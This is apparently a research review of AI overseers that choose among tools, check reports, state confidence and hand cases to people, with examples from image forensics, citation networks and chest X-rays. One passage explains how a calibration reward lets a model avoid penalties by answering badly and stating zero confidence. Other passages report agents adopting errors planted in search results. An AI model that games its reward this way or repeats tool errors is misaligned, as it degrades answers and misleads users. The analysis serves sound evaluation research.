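The router and the scheduler are both versions of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads images and text. Huang and colleagues trained the router by rewarding it for naming the right track, but gave the scheduler only written instructions. They run just one detector per picture so that the system never has to resolve a conflict between detectors.

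The table compares UniShield with fixed choices and votes. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a random fake a higher score than a random genuine picture.

| Method | Local edits, accuracy | AI-generated, accuracy | Faces, AUC | Documents, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the language-model detector | 94.5% | 81.0% | 0.897 | 0.567 |
| Always the conventional detector | 92.1% | 92.7% | 0.908 | 0.633 |
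| Fake if any detector flags it | 59.7% | 51.0% | 0.660 | 0.594 |
| Majority vote | 78.1% | 83.2% | 0.751 | 0.603 |
| UniShield | 97.1% | 94.2% | 0.913 | 0.736 |

UniShield beat the better fixed choice on every track. The margin was wide on documents but at most 2.6 points in accuracy on the others. The votes did badly because they included detectors built for other kinds of forgery.

These tests probably make routing look easier than it is. Each benchmark belongs to one track, and a model can easily tell a scanned document from a face. A suspicious landscape image is harder to route, because nothing obvious shows whether someone edited it or generated all of it, and if it is genuine, neither track is right.

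A wrong choice of detector within a track can also decide the verdict. UniShield has two detectors for AI-generated pictures, AIDE and FakeVLM. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, AIDE labelled nearly every picture real, while FakeVLM labelled most of them fake. On similar pictures, UniShield's verdict would depend more on which detector the scheduler picked than on whether the picture was fake.

### Deciding again after each report

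*FACT* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lets the overseer reconsider as evidence arrives. Its toolbox contains five detectors and eight simpler measurements of properties such as noise, compression and frequency. At each step, the overseer has the picture and all the reports so far, and either calls another tool or stops and answers "real" or "AI". It can therefore call a third tool when two reports conflict, or stop after a clear first result.

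The overseer is Qwen3-VL-8B, a fairly small model, which learns the procedure in three stages:

1. GPT-5.1 investigates labelled pictures by following written instructions. It then sees the correct answers and proposes a revision, which the system keeps only if it improves accuracy on a separate batch. If GPT-5.1 trusted frequency patterns too much on compressed photographs, for example, the revision might tell it to check compression first.
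2. GPT-5.1 works through more pictures with the final instructions, and Qwen3-VL-8B learns to imitate its tool calls and answers.
3. Qwen3-VL-8B tries each picture several times, and training reinforces the attempts with the highest rewards.

The reward in the third stage is 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for "uncertain", minus 0.01 times the total cost of the tools. There are also small penalties for invalid calls and badly formed answers. Raising the probability of a right answer by one percentage point adds 0.02 to the expected reward, so a tool that costs 1 is worth calling if it raises that probability by more than half a percentage point. The model has no reason to answer "uncertain", because with only two possible answers, the more likely one is right at least half the time and its expected reward is never below zero.

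The table gives accuracy on three test sets. STD3K has 3,200 pictures from many sources. The fakes in NewGen-900 come from nine recent generators that were not used in FACT's training.

| Method | STD3K | NewGen-900 | AIGCDetectionBenchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single detector in the toolbox | 78.6% | 76.9% | 96.8% |
| Majority vote of the five detectors | 73.0% | 75.3% | 95.5% |
| UniShield | not tested | not tested | 94.2% |
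| FACT | 91.4% | 82.4% | 98.8% |

FACT's 4.6-point lead over UniShield is weak evidence that deciding again is better than choosing once. The systems use different toolboxes, and one of FACT's detectors, Community Forensics, on its own beat UniShield by 2.6 points. Chen and colleagues also took UniShield's figure from its paper instead of running the system themselves. A fairer test would give FACT's toolbox to a router that could choose only one tool.

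The lead over single detectors and votes is more convincing, but part of it may come from GPT-5.1's own judgement of the picture. GPT-5.1 was right on 87.9% of STD3K when asked directly, without the learned procedure. But it was right on 50.8% of NewGen-900, and the written instructions and tools raised this to 75.1%.

The two kinds of tool complemented each other. Across both sets, accuracy was 82.9% with only the simple measurements, 82.5% with only the detectors, and 90.7% with both. Charging for tools had little effect on accuracy. In NewGen-900, it reduced the average cost per picture from 1.55 to 1.38 and lowered accuracy by 0.12 points, or about one picture in 900.

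### An agent that repeated its tool's answer

FACT's overseer learned when to consult another tool. *When the Tool Decides* (Wang and Vemuri, 2026) tests language models without that training. The tool was a graph neural network, which classifies an item in a network from its own features and those of the items linked to it. The task was to assign each paper in a citation network to one of 40 subjects.

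The agent, Qwen2.5-7B, had each paper's title and the start of its abstract, and could make up to six tool calls. One kind of call returned the graph network's label and confidence, another returned a score meant to warn that the label might be wrong, and a third returned the probability of a link to another paper.

The agent gave the graph network's answer on 97.6% to 99.2% of papers, depending on how many linked papers shared the paper's subject. In 83% of queries, it made one call to get the label and did not read the warning score. Only 17% to 37% of its answers matched those it gave without any tool.

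Wang and Vemuri also tested a version of the agent with a different tool, which looked up the known subjects of up to ten linked papers. The table gives accuracy over five runs, each with 50 papers per row.

| Linked papers on the same subject | Graph network alone | Agent with graph network | Agent with lookup tool | Agent without tools | Perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30% | 30% | 29% | 13% | 16% | 41% |
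| 30% to 70% | 44% | 44% | 40% | 20% | 62% |
| 70% or more | 71% | 71% | 81% | 42% | 93% |

The perfect selector has access to the right answer and picks any version of the agent that gave it. Wang and Vemuri treat the performance gap between this selector and the agent with the graph network as the loss caused by deference, and argue that the agent ignored better alternatives.

That goes too far, because following the graph network was a sensible default for the agent that had it. That agent couldn't use the lookup tool, so its only alternative was its own judgement, which was much less accurate in every row. The better criticism is that the agent didn't check the warning score it had, although the experiment doesn't show whether checking would have helped.

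The perfect selector is also a much higher standard than the ideal gate. Suppose two sources are each right on 60% of cases, their errors are independent, and nothing visible shows which one is right. The ideal gate scores 60%, because it has no basis for choosing between them. A perfect selector scores 84%, because at least one source is right that often. Some of the gap in the table may have the same cause, and no gate could close that part.

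### How much a gate could recover

Wang and Vemuri then built gates to choose between the versions of the agent. The simplest gate measures how much a paper's linked papers agree on a subject. If their agreement exceeds 0.4, the gate uses the agent with the lookup tool. Otherwise, it uses the agent with the graph network.

The gate raised accuracy from 0.71 to 0.83 where most linked papers shared the paper's subject, but lowered it in the other two groups, from 0.44 to 0.41 and from 0.29 to 0.18. Overall, accuracy fell from 0.481 to 0.475, compared with 0.656 for the perfect selector. The losses probably occurred because linked papers can share a subject with each other but not with the paper in question. For example, the gate would treat a statistics paper cited only by biologists as an easy case.

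The overall gain of 0.07 in the first run disappeared over five runs. A second gate learned from four features: agreement among linked papers, the graph network's confidence, the number of links, and disagreement among neighbours. It did no better than the simple gate with a retuned threshold (0.496 against 0.499).

The gates may have failed because they were badly designed or because the four features don't show which source is right. To find out, Wang and Vemuri used two methods that assume little about the form of the rule. For each paper, the first method finds the 31 papers from the other runs with the most similar features and uses the source that did best on them. The second splits each feature at its median and uses the best source within each group. If the features determined which source was right, similar papers would usually have the same best source, and both methods should perform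 nearly as well as the perfect selector.

The first method reached 0.537 and the second 0.508. Both scored about 0.47 with shuffled features, so the features carry some information. But the perfect selector scored 0.175 higher than the agent with the graph network, and the two methods recovered only 0.056 and 0.027 of that gap, or about a third and a sixth. Wang and Vemuri conclude that the main limit appears to be the information available rather than the design of the gate.

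The result supports this conclusion but doesn't establish a maximum. Each method is itself a gate trained on about 600 papers, so a better method with more data might recover more from the same features. Design also made some difference, since the first method beat the learned gate by four points. The four features leave out the warning score and the paper's text, either of which might help. Wang and Vemuri acknowledge that their estimate doesn't prove that no feature could help.

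They found a similar limit on a network of Wikipedia articles about computer science, where the two methods recovered 12% to 14% of the gap. The agent again gave the graph network's answer on at least 96% of articles. However, the lookup tool did better than the graph network where few linked articles shared the subject (38% to 25%) and worse where most did (85% to 96%), the reverse of the pattern among the papers. A gate trained on one network could therefore make the wrong choice on the other.

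### Whether stronger models defer more

Wang and Vemuri claim in their title that stronger models defer more. Qwen2.5 gave the graph network's answer 60% of the time with 1.5 billion parameters, 97% with 3 billion and 98% with 7 billion. An even smaller version could barely call the tool.

Nearly all of the increase comes between the two smallest models that could use the tool. The smaller of these was 12 to 28 points less accurate than the graph network, so its departures from the network's answers were mostly mistakes rather than good judgement. Every agent's prompt also included an instruction to gather evidence from tools before answering, which explains why they called the tool and may have encouraged them to accept its result.

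Two other models of about 7 billion parameters deferred to the tool much less. With the same tool and an English version of the prompt, Mistral-7B gave the graph network's answer 53% of the time and OLMo-2-7B 60%, compared with 98% for Qwen2.5-7B. Both would have done better by always following the graph network, which was right on 49% of papers, while Mistral-7B was right on 32% and OLMo-2-7B on 36%.

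Wang and Vemuri also claim that deferring to the tool does more harm as models become more capable. As the model grew from 3 to 7 billion parameters, the perfect selector's lead rose from 12 to 22 points where most linked papers shared the subject, but didn't clearly change elsewhere. The lead grew because the other versions of the agent improved, including the one with the lookup tool, so the increase doesn't show that the agent with the graph network had become worse at judging its tool.

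In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, by contrast, larger models usually adopted fewer plausible errors from tools. Across five pairs of models that differed mainly in size, each tested with three tools, the larger model adopted fewer errors in 13 of the 15 comparisons. Even frontier models, however, adopted about half of the errors planted in search results. Two Qwen3 models also adopted fewer errors with all three tools when they reasoned before answering. For the larger one, the rate in search fell from 75.7% to 57.7%.

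Wang and Vemuri count agreement with a tool whether the tool is right or wrong, and agreement is often correct when the tool has better information than the agent. The other study counts only the adoption of errors, on questions that the models could often answer themselves. In all five pairs, the larger model answered more of the search questions correctly without the tool, which gave it better grounds for rejecting a false result. That advantage is only part of the explanation, because even on questions that each model could answer unaided, the larger one gave up fewer correct answers in four of the five pairs.

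## Checking a report, stating confidence and handing over

An overseer that doubts a tool's report can run another check or hand the case to a person instead of accepting or rejecting the report at once. Both options take resources, and choosing well depends on knowing how likely the overseer is to be wrong.

### What a check is worth

The usual measure of a check's value is the expected benefit of learning its result before making the decision. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* cites a 1959 work by Schlaifer for this definition. As a formula,

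net value of a check = expected cost of the best decision now − expected cost of the best decision after the result − price of the check

The second term is an average over the possible results, weighted by their probability. The check is worth doing if the net value is positive. If every possible result would lead to the same decision, the first two terms are equal and the overseer loses the resources spent on the check.

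Suppose the invented detector has flagged a picture, which puts the probability of a fake at 25%, or 200 fakes in 800 such pictures. The overseer can run a second, independent detector with the same error rates. A wrongful rejection counts as a loss of 1 and a missed fake as a loss of 2.

- Without the second detector, the overseer does best to accept all 800. It misses 200 fakes, at a cost of 400.
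- The second detector flags 135 of the fakes and 135 of the genuine pictures. The overseer rejects those 270 and accepts the rest, which include 65 fakes. The cost is 135 × 1 + 65 × 2 = 265.

The second detector saves 135 over 800 pictures, so it is worth running if it costs less than about 0.17 per picture.

The same check is worthless if the two mistakes are equally bad, because a second alarm raises the probability of a fake only to 50%, where rejecting is no better than accepting. It is also worthless if a missed fake is more than about seven times as bad as a wrongful rejection, because the overseer should then reject the picture even after a clean second result, which leaves a 12% chance of a fake. If the second detector is a copy of the first, it always repeats the alarm, so it is worthless however bad each mistake is.

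Stanford University's *Value-of-Information* adds that free information can't make a decision-maker worse off, which is true only if the decision-maker uses it correctly. Tan and colleagues' language model did worse with randomly chosen forensic programs than with none.

### Which checks language models buy

Chu and Huang tested whether language models buy checks when they should. They wrote 324 short text games. In each one, a model works with an imperfect partner and makes three decisions. The rules give every probability and price.

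In one scenario, a partner can do three jobs. The first and third are in area X, and the second is in area Y. In each area, the partner has a 70% chance of being strong, which means it succeeds 90% of the time. Otherwise, it is weak and succeeds 30% of the time. For each job, the model can delegate to the partner for free or pay for a backup that always succeeds. A failure costs 4, 8 or 12, depending on the job, and the backup costs 1.8, 2.6 or 3.5. After the first job, there is a 40% chance that a software change redraws the partner's strength in X, with strong and weak equally likely.

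If the partner succeeds at the first job, the chance that it is strong in X rises to 87.5%, then falls to 72.5% because of the possible software change. The final job then has a 26.5% chance of failing, so delegating it has an expected cost of 12 × 0.265 = 3.18. That is less than the backup's 3.5, so the model should delegate. If the partner fails at the first job, the expected cost of delegating the final job is 5.88, so the model should buy the backup. The result of the Y job doesn't affect this choice.

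Delegating the first job therefore also tests the partner for free, whereas using the backup would give no information about the partner. The expected total cost is 6.63 if the model delegates first and 7.54 if it starts with the backup.

Because the rules are complete, Chu and Huang could calculate the best action at every point by working backwards from the last decision:

expected total cost of an action = its expected immediate cost + average, over its possible results, of the lowest expected cost from then on

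The first column of results gives the share of scenarios in which a model made the best choice all three times. The other columns come from 74 scenarios in which the model could first pay to test one of two partners, one of whom might then be replaced. Testing was worth its price in 42 of these scenarios and not in the other 32.

| Model | All three choices best | Unnecessary tests (of 32) | Of these, worthless even if free | Useful tests skipped (of 42) |
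|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 26 | 15 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 13 | 6 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 29 | 18 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 21 | 12 | 8 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 14 | 8 | 5 |

The models bought an unnecessary test in 108 of 224 possible cases and skipped a useful one in only 21 of 294. Of the 108 unnecessary tests, 61 could not have reduced later costs. All but one of the 108 were on the partner that would stay. That is the sensible partner to test because the result remains relevant, but the information was still worth less than the test cost.

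In one scenario, an archive team could pay 0.30 to test a junior source. The expected total cost was 10.009 without the test and 10.262 with it. Excluding the price of the test, the second figure would be 9.962, so the information saved 0.046 but cost more than six times as much. Sol skipped the test, and the other six models bought it. Gemini saw the source pass and then made the best choice at every later step, so its results alone would not have revealed that buying the test was a mistake.

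Most of these mistakes had small consequences. The archive test added 2.5% to the expected cost. Across all its decisions, Sonnet's average loss was 6.7% of the gap between the best and worst available actions, although it made all three choices correctly in only 62.3% of scenarios. The all-or-nothing score also penalises formatting, because a response that the program couldn't read ended the game and counted as an error. This affected DeepSeek and Qwen in particular.

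These scenarios listed a test as one of the options, so the results don't necessarily conflict with the finding that models adopt errors from corrupted tools. Models did worse when ordinary work could serve as the test. In 15 scenarios, the best first choice had a slightly higher immediate cost but revealed something useful about a partner. Haiku chose the lower immediate cost in all 15 and Sonnet in 14. In one scenario, reserving the routes suggested by two advisers had an expected immediate cost of 1.837, compared with 1.860 for relying on one adviser. But reserving both showed only whether at least one route had worked, and it made the expected total cost 0.60 higher.

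Seven of the 15 scenarios had a counterpart in which the model could buy similar information as an explicit audit. Sonnet bought the audit in every counterpart but missed the information in every original. Its willingness to buy a labelled test is therefore poor evidence that it would notice an unlabelled one, such as running a detector on a picture of known origin.

### Supplying the exact probabilities

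A model might choose badly because it misjudges its partner or because it misuses a correct judgement. To separate these causes, Chu and Huang repeated 24 scenarios and gave the models the exact probability of each possible state of the partner before every decision, but did not tell them which action was best.

Haiku corrected six of its eight errors but made five new ones. Luna corrected four of its six and made three new ones. Sol, which had made no errors, made one. In the 396 pairs of decisions where a model had the same history and gave a readable answer both times, the models corrected 18 errors and made 10 new ones when they had the probabilities. Qwen went from 12 perfect scenarios to 20. Only two of its readable answers changed from wrong to right, so most of its gain must have come from giving more answers that the program could read.

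Some of these changes may be noise, because each model played each scenario only once. Even so, accurate reliability estimates did not remove most of the difficulty for models like Haiku and Luna. These models may also need the next step, the expected cost of each action.

Sol's near-perfect score shows that it can work out what to do when the rules specify how often a partner fails, how serious a failure is and how likely the partner is to have changed. Outside such games, nobody gives the overseer this information. When it uses an image detector on an unfamiliar picture, for example, it usually has to estimate all three. The games also end after three decisions, so a partner has no time to change gradually or build up a long record.

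### How tools affect stated confidence

A model that doesn't check further can still state its confidence to the user, though models that adopted errors from corrupted tools seldom gave a warning. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied how tools affect a model's stated confidence. They compared three versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B: one without tools, one instructed to use a tool, and one trained to use it with reinforcement learning. The tool was a search engine for factual questions and a Python interpreter for mathematical ones.

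They measured the model's average stated confidence on the questions that all three versions got wrong, so that they compared the same questions each time. A well-calibrated model would have low confidence on most of them. Each result in the table shows accuracy on the whole set, followed by this average confidence.

| Question set | Tool | No tool | Instructed to use it | Trained to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
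| NQ | Search | 15.5% / 0.88 | 34.3% / 0.90 | 43.1% / 0.95 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 18.7% / 0.86 | 22.4% / 0.91 | 27.4% / 0.97 |
| AIME 2024 | Python | 12.2% / 0.97 | 4.4% / 0.92 | 18.2% / 0.87 |
| AIME 2025 | Python | 15.7% / 0.97 | 5.8% / 0.90 | 19.8% / 0.88 |
| MATH-500 | Python | 63.4% / 0.97 | 48.6% / 0.91 | 77.0% / 0.89 |

Search made the model more accurate but also more confident in its wrong answers, while Python made it less confident in them. Xuan and colleagues suggest this is because a faulty program often stops with an error message, whereas a search nearly always returns something. The model may then treat having searched as evidence that its answer is right.

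This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. Each tool was used on a different kind of question, so part of the contrast could come from the questions being mathematical. The benefit of Python is also relative, because the trained model was still 87% to 89% confident in its wrong mathematical answers, about as confident as it was in its wrong factual answers without search.

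Question difficulty mattered at least as much as the tool. With Python, the trained model's expected calibration error was 0.69 on both sets of AIME competition problems and 0.15 on the easier MATH-500. With search, it was 0.53 on NQ and 0.70 on HotpotQA.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Xuan and colleagues then trained search models to state better confidence. The difficulty was to find a reward that improved the stated confidence without making the answers worse. One option they tested was

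reward = outcome − (confidence − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward makes it best to state the true probability of being right. But a right answer with a confidence of 0 earns 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a wrong answer with a confidence of 0. A model can therefore avoid any penalty by answering badly and admitting it. Qwen2.5-3B's calibration error on NQ fell from 0.53 to 0.09 with this reward, but its accuracy fell from 43.1% to 22.3%.

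Their preferred reward keeps right and wrong answers apart:

reward for a right answer = 1 + β₁ × (1 − (1 − confidence)²)

reward for a wrong answer = −β₂ × confidence²

A right answer now earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0. If β₁ and β₂ are both 1, an answer with a confidence of 0.9 earns 1.99 if it is right and loses 0.81 if it is wrong. A model that is right with probability p gets the highest expected reward by stating

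confidence = p × β₁ ÷ (p × β₁ + (1 − p) × β₂)

This equals p only when β₁ and β₂ are equal. If β₂ were twice β₁, a model with a 50% chance of being right would do best to state 33%.

The table gives the expected calibration error of models trained only to search and answer, followed by the error of models trained with this reward.

| Model | NQ | HotpotQA | SimpleQA-verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.53 → 0.30 | 0.70 → 0.29 | 0.61 → 0.19 |
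| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.36 → 0.24 | 0.42 → 0.33 | 0.44 → 0.15 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.45 → 0.27 | 0.41 → 0.27 | 0.29 → 0.11 |

Accuracy fell by at most 0.7 percentage points and rose by as much as 8.2. The gains carried over to SimpleQA-verified, a set of factual questions not used in training. The models trained with a search engine that covered a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and Xuan and colleagues report that calibration also improved when the models switched to live web search.

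The mathematics results come from a separate model trained with the same reward, so they concern the training method and not whether a search model's behaviour carries over. The calibration error fell from 0.15 to 0.06 on MATH-500. It also fell from 0.69 to 0.57 on AIME 2024 and from 0.69 to 0.52 on AIME 2025, but the model was still badly overconfident on both.

A simpler correction, temperature scaling, might have achieved some of this. In Xuan and colleagues' comparison, it reduced Qwen2.5-3B's error on NQ only from 0.53 to 0.50, but they set the temperature to 1.5 in advance instead of fitting it to held-out examples as Guo and colleagues did. The training also changed which answers the model was most confident in, which temperature scaling cannot do. On NQ, the probability that Qwen2.5-3B was more confident in a random right answer than in a random wrong one rose from 60% to 70%.

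### Chow's rule

An overseer with a trustworthy probability can use it to decide when to hand a case over. The best rule for doing so comes from C. K. Chow, whose papers of 1957 and 1970, cited in *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Abstention* (2025), dealt with automatic recognition. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes how the rule depends on three costs:

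c = (cost of handing over − cost of a right answer) ÷ (cost of a wrong answer − cost of a right answer)

The overseer should answer only if the probability that its best answer is right is above 1 − c. Suppose the penalty is 0 for a right answer, 10 for a wrong one and 2 for handing over. Then c is 2/10 = 0.2, and the overseer should answer only when it is more than 80% sure. At exactly 80%, answering has an expected penalty of 0.2 × 10 = 2, the same as handing over.

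The formula also shows how Chen and colleagues could have made "uncertain" a worthwhile answer for their forensic model, FACT. The rewards they used make c equal to 0.5, so abstaining never increases the model's expected reward. Increasing the reward for "uncertain" from 0 to 0.6 would lower c to 0.2 and raise the threshold to 80%.

If the two kinds of mistake cause different losses, the overseer compares the expected losses from accepting the picture, rejecting it and sending it for review. Suppose again that a missed fake counts as a loss of 2 and a wrongful rejection as 1, and that a review counts as 0.2. Accepting has the lowest expected loss when the probability of a fake is below 10%, rejecting when it is above 80%, and review in between. After an alarm from the invented detector, the probability is 25%, so the overseer sends the picture to a reviewer. After a clean result, it is 4.5%,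 so the overseer accepts the picture.

According to *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015), Chow also showed that the first cases a system hands over remove the most errors, and each later one removes fewer. With a threshold of 80%, the overseer would have answered the last cases to qualify correctly four times out of five, so a person has to review five of them to prevent one error. With a threshold of 95%, a person has to review 20.

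### When the stated confidence is wrong

Chow's rule is best only if the probabilities are correct. Suppose a mistake counts as a loss of 1 and a review as a loss of 0.2, so the rule hands over any case with confidence below 80%. An overseer that is right on 70% of cases but always states 95% confidence never hands anything over. Its average loss is 0.3 per case, while sending every case to a reviewer would give a loss of 0.2.

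Xuan and colleagues' search model came close to this. On the NQ questions that all three versions got wrong, the trained version had an average confidence of 0.948. A threshold of 80% would have let through at least 74% of those wrong answers, because the average could not otherwise be that high.

Errors in the overseer's confidence change a decision only when they move a case across the decision threshold, so the overseer doesn't need to be well calibrated at every level of confidence. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a threshold of 80%, a true probability of 88% leads to the same decision as one of 96%.

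Some overconfidence is therefore easy to correct. If an overseer is right in 80% of the cases where it states 95% confidence, and higher stated confidence always means higher accuracy, a developer can set the threshold at 95% instead of 80%. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues, who found that Chow's rule does badly when the probability estimates contain significant errors. They proposed a separate threshold for each class. An overseer that is overconfident only when it calls a picture fake could have a higher threshold for "fake" than for "genuine". Separate thresholds for different tools might also help, since a stated 90% after a search may correspond to a different accuracy from a stated 90% after running code.

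Moving the threshold doesn't help if the overseer is as confident when wrong as when right. Before the extra training, Qwen2.5-3B gave a right answer on NQ higher confidence than a wrong one only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At any threshold, it would either keep many of its errors or hand over a large share of its correct answers too.

### The case for forensic agents that escalate

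*Don't Guess, Escalate* (Boato, Montibeller and colleagues, 2025) argues that image forensics should adopt abstention as a principle. It proposes an agent that chooses detectors for each file, examines the file's metadata and searches for its origin. The agent would report a verdict with a calibrated confidence, or decline to give one if the evidence is weak or contradictory.

Boato and colleagues start their argument from the detectors' failures on pictures from new generators, which companies release almost continuously. Combining several detectors into one score can improve accuracy, but it hides which evidence decided the verdict. They add that developers rarely calibrate forensic confidence scores, and that nobody knows much about how the scores behave on unfamiliar pictures. A system that has to answer every time will therefore give some verdicts that look much firmer than they are.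 A false alarm can damage someone's reputation or mislead a court, so an answer of "undetermined" may be better.

They recommend borrowing from fields such as medical imaging and weather forecasting, which have better methods for matching probabilities to actual error rates. One such method, conformal prediction, uses cases with known answers to set the threshold for abstaining and guarantees a limit on errors. But the guarantee assumes that new cases are like the known ones, so it is weakest for pictures from a new generator, the situation that most worries Boato and colleagues.

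They also want the thresholds to depend on the context, because errors have different consequences in a newsroom and a police investigation. The agent would record every tool, version and setting it used, so that another analyst could repeat the work and a developer could later find which tool had caused an error.

The article is a position paper and contains no experiments. Three of its five authors founded or run Truebees, a company that may have a commercial interest in such agents. The argument for abstaining follows from Chow's rule regardless of who makes it, but the article gives no evidence that such an agent can produce the calibrated confidence the rule requires. It also doesn't estimate what the reviews would cost.

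### Workload, delay and reviewers who trust the same tool

Sending every alarm to a person could require a very large number of reviews. In the earlier example, the invented detector raises 540 alarms among 2,000 pictures. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take 90 hours, and one in four of the flagged pictures would be fake. If only 1% of the 2,000 pictures were fake, the reviewer would still receive about 459 alarms, and only one in 34 would be correct.

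Sending a picture to a human reviewer whenever detectors disagree would also create a lot of work, because they disagree often. A fake that every detector missed would still not reach a reviewer.

Handing over also takes time, and delays grow quickly as reviewers approach full capacity. Suppose pictures arrive at random and one reviewer needs ten minutes for each on average. In the simplest queueing model, the average time from arrival to verdict is 20 minutes if three pictures arrive per hour, one hour if five arrive, and two hours if five and a half arrive. A verdict after two hours may be of little use for a photograph of breaking news.

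The penalty for handing over therefore varies from case to case. The version of Chow's rule in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) allows for this, so an urgent picture can have a lower threshold than a routine one. In a queue, the penalty also depends on how many other pictures are waiting, since each new one delays the rest. An overseer that ignores the queue will hand over too many cases when reviewers are busiest.

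Chow's rule leaves the reviewer's own mistakes inside the cost of handing over. With costs measured in units of one mistake, a review is worthwhile only if

overseer's chance of error > price of the review + reviewer's chance of error on the same case

A reviewer's average accuracy is not enough for this comparison, because the overseer hands over the harder cases.

The reviewer may also trust the same tool. Suppose a reviewer working alone would be right on 90% of the flagged pictures. If she sees the detector's alarm first and follows it on half of them, she will be right on only 25% of that half, because only 25% of flagged pictures are fake. Her overall accuracy will be 0.5 × 25% + 0.5 × 90% = 57.5%, which is lower than the 75% achieved by accepting every flagged picture as real without review.

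Boato and colleagues want their agent to explain its reasoning in terms that judges and journalists can follow. Such an explanation can help a reviewer find and test the evidence, but it could also make her more likely to accept a wrong verdict, particularly if she can't interpret a noise pattern or a frequency spectrum herself. As a precaution, she could record her own judgement before seeing the agent's.

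A reviewer can add the most when she has evidence the detectors lack. If she only looks at the same picture and heat map, she may repeat the tool's mistake. Asking the photographer for the original file or finding an earlier version of the picture could change the decision even when every detector agrees.

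## The same problem in medicine, fact-checking and code security

Like an image detector that raises false alarms on unsuitable pictures, the satellite-image tools and graph networks failed on certain kinds of case. How closely another field resembles image forensics depends on what limits the cases a tool handles reliably, whether the overseer can see that a case is outside those limits, whether the available tools make the same mistakes, and how soon anyone learns the truth.

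### Two models that read chest X-rays

In *Which Tool Response Should I Trust?*, Huai, Yang and Li (2026) built an agent that answers multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. The overseer is Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model that reads images and text. Its tools are two medical models, MedGemma-4B and Lingshu-7B, which answer the same questions and often disagree.

The agent learns which tool to trust by trial and error. During training, it attempts each question several times and is told to pick one tool at random when the two disagree. A right answer earns a reward of 1, and correct formatting earns up to 0.2 more. Training then makes the better-rewarded choices more likely, so the agent can learn to prefer one tool for some kinds of question and the other for the rest. It keeps no written record of either tool's reliability.

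Huai and colleagues tested the agent on 618 questions from three collections, always on questions that it had not trained on.

| Method | All questions | Rad-Restruct | SLAKE | OpenI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer without tools | 52.4% | 55.7% | 70.7% | 45.5% |
| MedGemma alone | 66.7% | 60.0% | 78.9% | 64.7% |
| Lingshu alone | 70.2% | 65.2% | 92.7% | 64.5% |
| Both tools, untrained overseer | 69.3% | 67.0% | 87.8% | 63.9% |
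| Both tools, trained overseer | 73.8% | 69.6% | 95.9% | 67.9% |

Without training, the overseer using both tools did slightly worse than Lingshu alone. In one example, it chose Lingshu's answer, which came with a detailed justification, over MedGemma's brief but correct one.

When the tools disagreed and one was right, the trained agent chose the right one 63.8% of the time, compared with 57.5% for the best untrained method. Huai and colleagues don't compare this with the simplest rule, always following Lingshu, but the result of that rule can be estimated from their figures. The percentages imply 174 such disagreements. Lingshu gave 22 more right answers than MedGemma overall, so it must have been right in 98 of the disagreements and MedGemma in 76. Always following Lingshu would therefore have been right about 56% of the time, and the trained agent chose correctly on only 13 more questions.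 On OpenI, the largest collection, the agent chose the right tool in 67 of 119 disagreements, not much better than chance.

The same figures show that the tools share errors. Both were wrong on 108 questions, compared with about 66 expected if their errors were independent within each collection. Choosing between the tools can't help on those 108 questions.

The tools' limits are also hard to see. An overseer can tell what a question is about more easily than whether the X-ray comes from a kind of patient or scanner that a tool handles badly. The agent was trained and tested on the same three collections, so the results don't show whether its preferences would suit another hospital. *CXReasonAgent* (2026), which describes another chest X-ray agent, acknowledges that it may pass on incorrect evidence from its tools and that nobody has established whether it can detect such errors.

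### Clinicians who receive wrong advice

Doctors also have difficulty overruling a tool. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious the image looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the experimenters had simulated it. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

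Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For those with moderate experience, the figures were 81.3% and 24.8%. The most experienced group held up better, at 82.3% and 45.5%.

Ten correct suggestions in a row are some reason to trust a system. The Laplace estimate from that record is 11 ÷ 12, or 92%. But the radiologists also had the mammogram, and the most experienced of them were better at using it to reject a wrong suggestion. According to the review, the figures don't carry over directly to clinical practice because the system was simulated.

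A tool whose errors mislead people can still help them on average. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* compares people's readings of X-rays before and after they received a heat map and an AI verdict. Accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. If those effects held, the feedback would improve average accuracy whenever the AI was right more than 26% of the time (4.8 ÷ (13.4 + 4.8)). Students gained 13.0 points from correct feedback and lost 9.6 from incorrect feedback, which raises the break-even point to 42%. People who are still learning therefore need a more reliable tool to benefit on average, but they are also least able to judge its reliability.

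People may not notice that a tool has misled them. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians made the right diagnosis in 62.5% of cases when a support system suggested it and in 40.0% when the system was wrong. They reported somewhat more confidence with the system than without it (p = 0.058, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance), but their confidence was not related to the system's accuracy.

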